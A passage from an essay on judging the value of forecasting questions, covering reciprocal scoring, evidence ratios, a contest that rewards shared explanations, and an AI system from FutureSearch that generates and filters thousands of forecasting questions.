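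An earlier experiment by Karger and others provides some evidence for reciprocal scoring in general. It found that predictions of other people's forecasts were often as accurate as direct forecasts of events. Predicting which questions other people will find informative may be harder. In the conditional trees study, five people who knew the worried experts well tried to rank the questions as the experts would. They did moderately well on the 2050 and 2070 questions, but their 2030 rankings were strongly negatively correlated with the experts'. For example, the experts ranked a question about AI systems buying things on their own second, while the five had placed it in the bottom half. This is weak evidence against the method, because there were only five people and they had no prize for accuracy, but it is one of the few tests of this skill.

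The evidence ratio has a similar bias, because disagreement on the panel lowers it. A panel of worried experts and sceptical superforecasters would give the question about aligned AI in 2070 a poor score because the two groups disagree about what the answer would mean.

Karger and colleagues also describe a contest that would suit original thinkers better. Each team gives the other its best explanations, and earns credit if these lead the other team to change its forecasts and become more accurate. A forecaster with an unusual idea therefore benefits from sharing it. However, this credit can't be awarded until the real outcomes are known, so the contest loses the speed that made reciprocal scoring attractive. An organiser could run both, using reciprocal scoring to remove poor questions and a separate prize, weighted by novelty, to reward good ones that nobody else proposed.

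### Questions written by AI

AI systems can now write thousands of forecasting questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the company FutureSearch. It started with 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, along with revenue forecasts for large American companies. AI agents searched the web and turned these into 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025. Other agents checked the questions, and 1,499 passed.

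Bosse and colleagues filtered questions for clear wording, for an answer that another AI agent could find, and for "overall quality", which meant that the answer was uncertain, that more research should improve the forecast, and that two good forecasters could reasonably differ by 20 points. Finally, they checked for questions with obvious answers. No filter tested whether the answer would matter to anyone. They wanted consequential questions but relied on the choice of source texts to provide them. They list relevance to decisions as a secondary quality because it depends on who is making the decision.

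The system is good at what it was built for. A person checked 100 of its questions and found that only three had to be cancelled, whereas Metaculus has historically cancelled about 8% of its own. Stronger AI models also scored better on the questions than weaker ones. But when outside forecasters reviewed 149 of them, they rejected 17% as trivial or uninteresting, about twice as many as they rejected as flawed. The collection includes serious questions about Iran's nuclear programme, but also one about whether the closing session of a climate conference would start on or after a particular Sunday.

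One instruction could make questions less important. It let the agents change a threshold to make the answer as uncertain as possible, ideally with a probability between 30% and 70%. If a country's debt becomes dangerous at 120% of national income but is likely to end up near 90%, the agent should ask about 90%. That question tests forecasting skill better, but a finance minister would rather know about 120%. Because the system starts from news articles, it also mostly finds issues that journalists have already noticed.

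The same project included an experiment that comes closer to measuring whether a question is worth asking. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five smaller questions to help answer the main one. Another model researched and forecast these, and the final forecaster saw the results. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. This small improvement might come partly from the extra research, done two days later. Having the agent spend the same effort on randomly chosen related questions would separate the effect of the extra research from the effect of the choice of questions.

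With that change, an organiser could reward question writers, human or AI, for how much their questions improve forecasts on a larger question. Unlike value of information, this score would depend on what happened rather than on what people expected to learn. It would work only for outcomes that arrive within a few months or years, and somebody would still have to choose the larger question.
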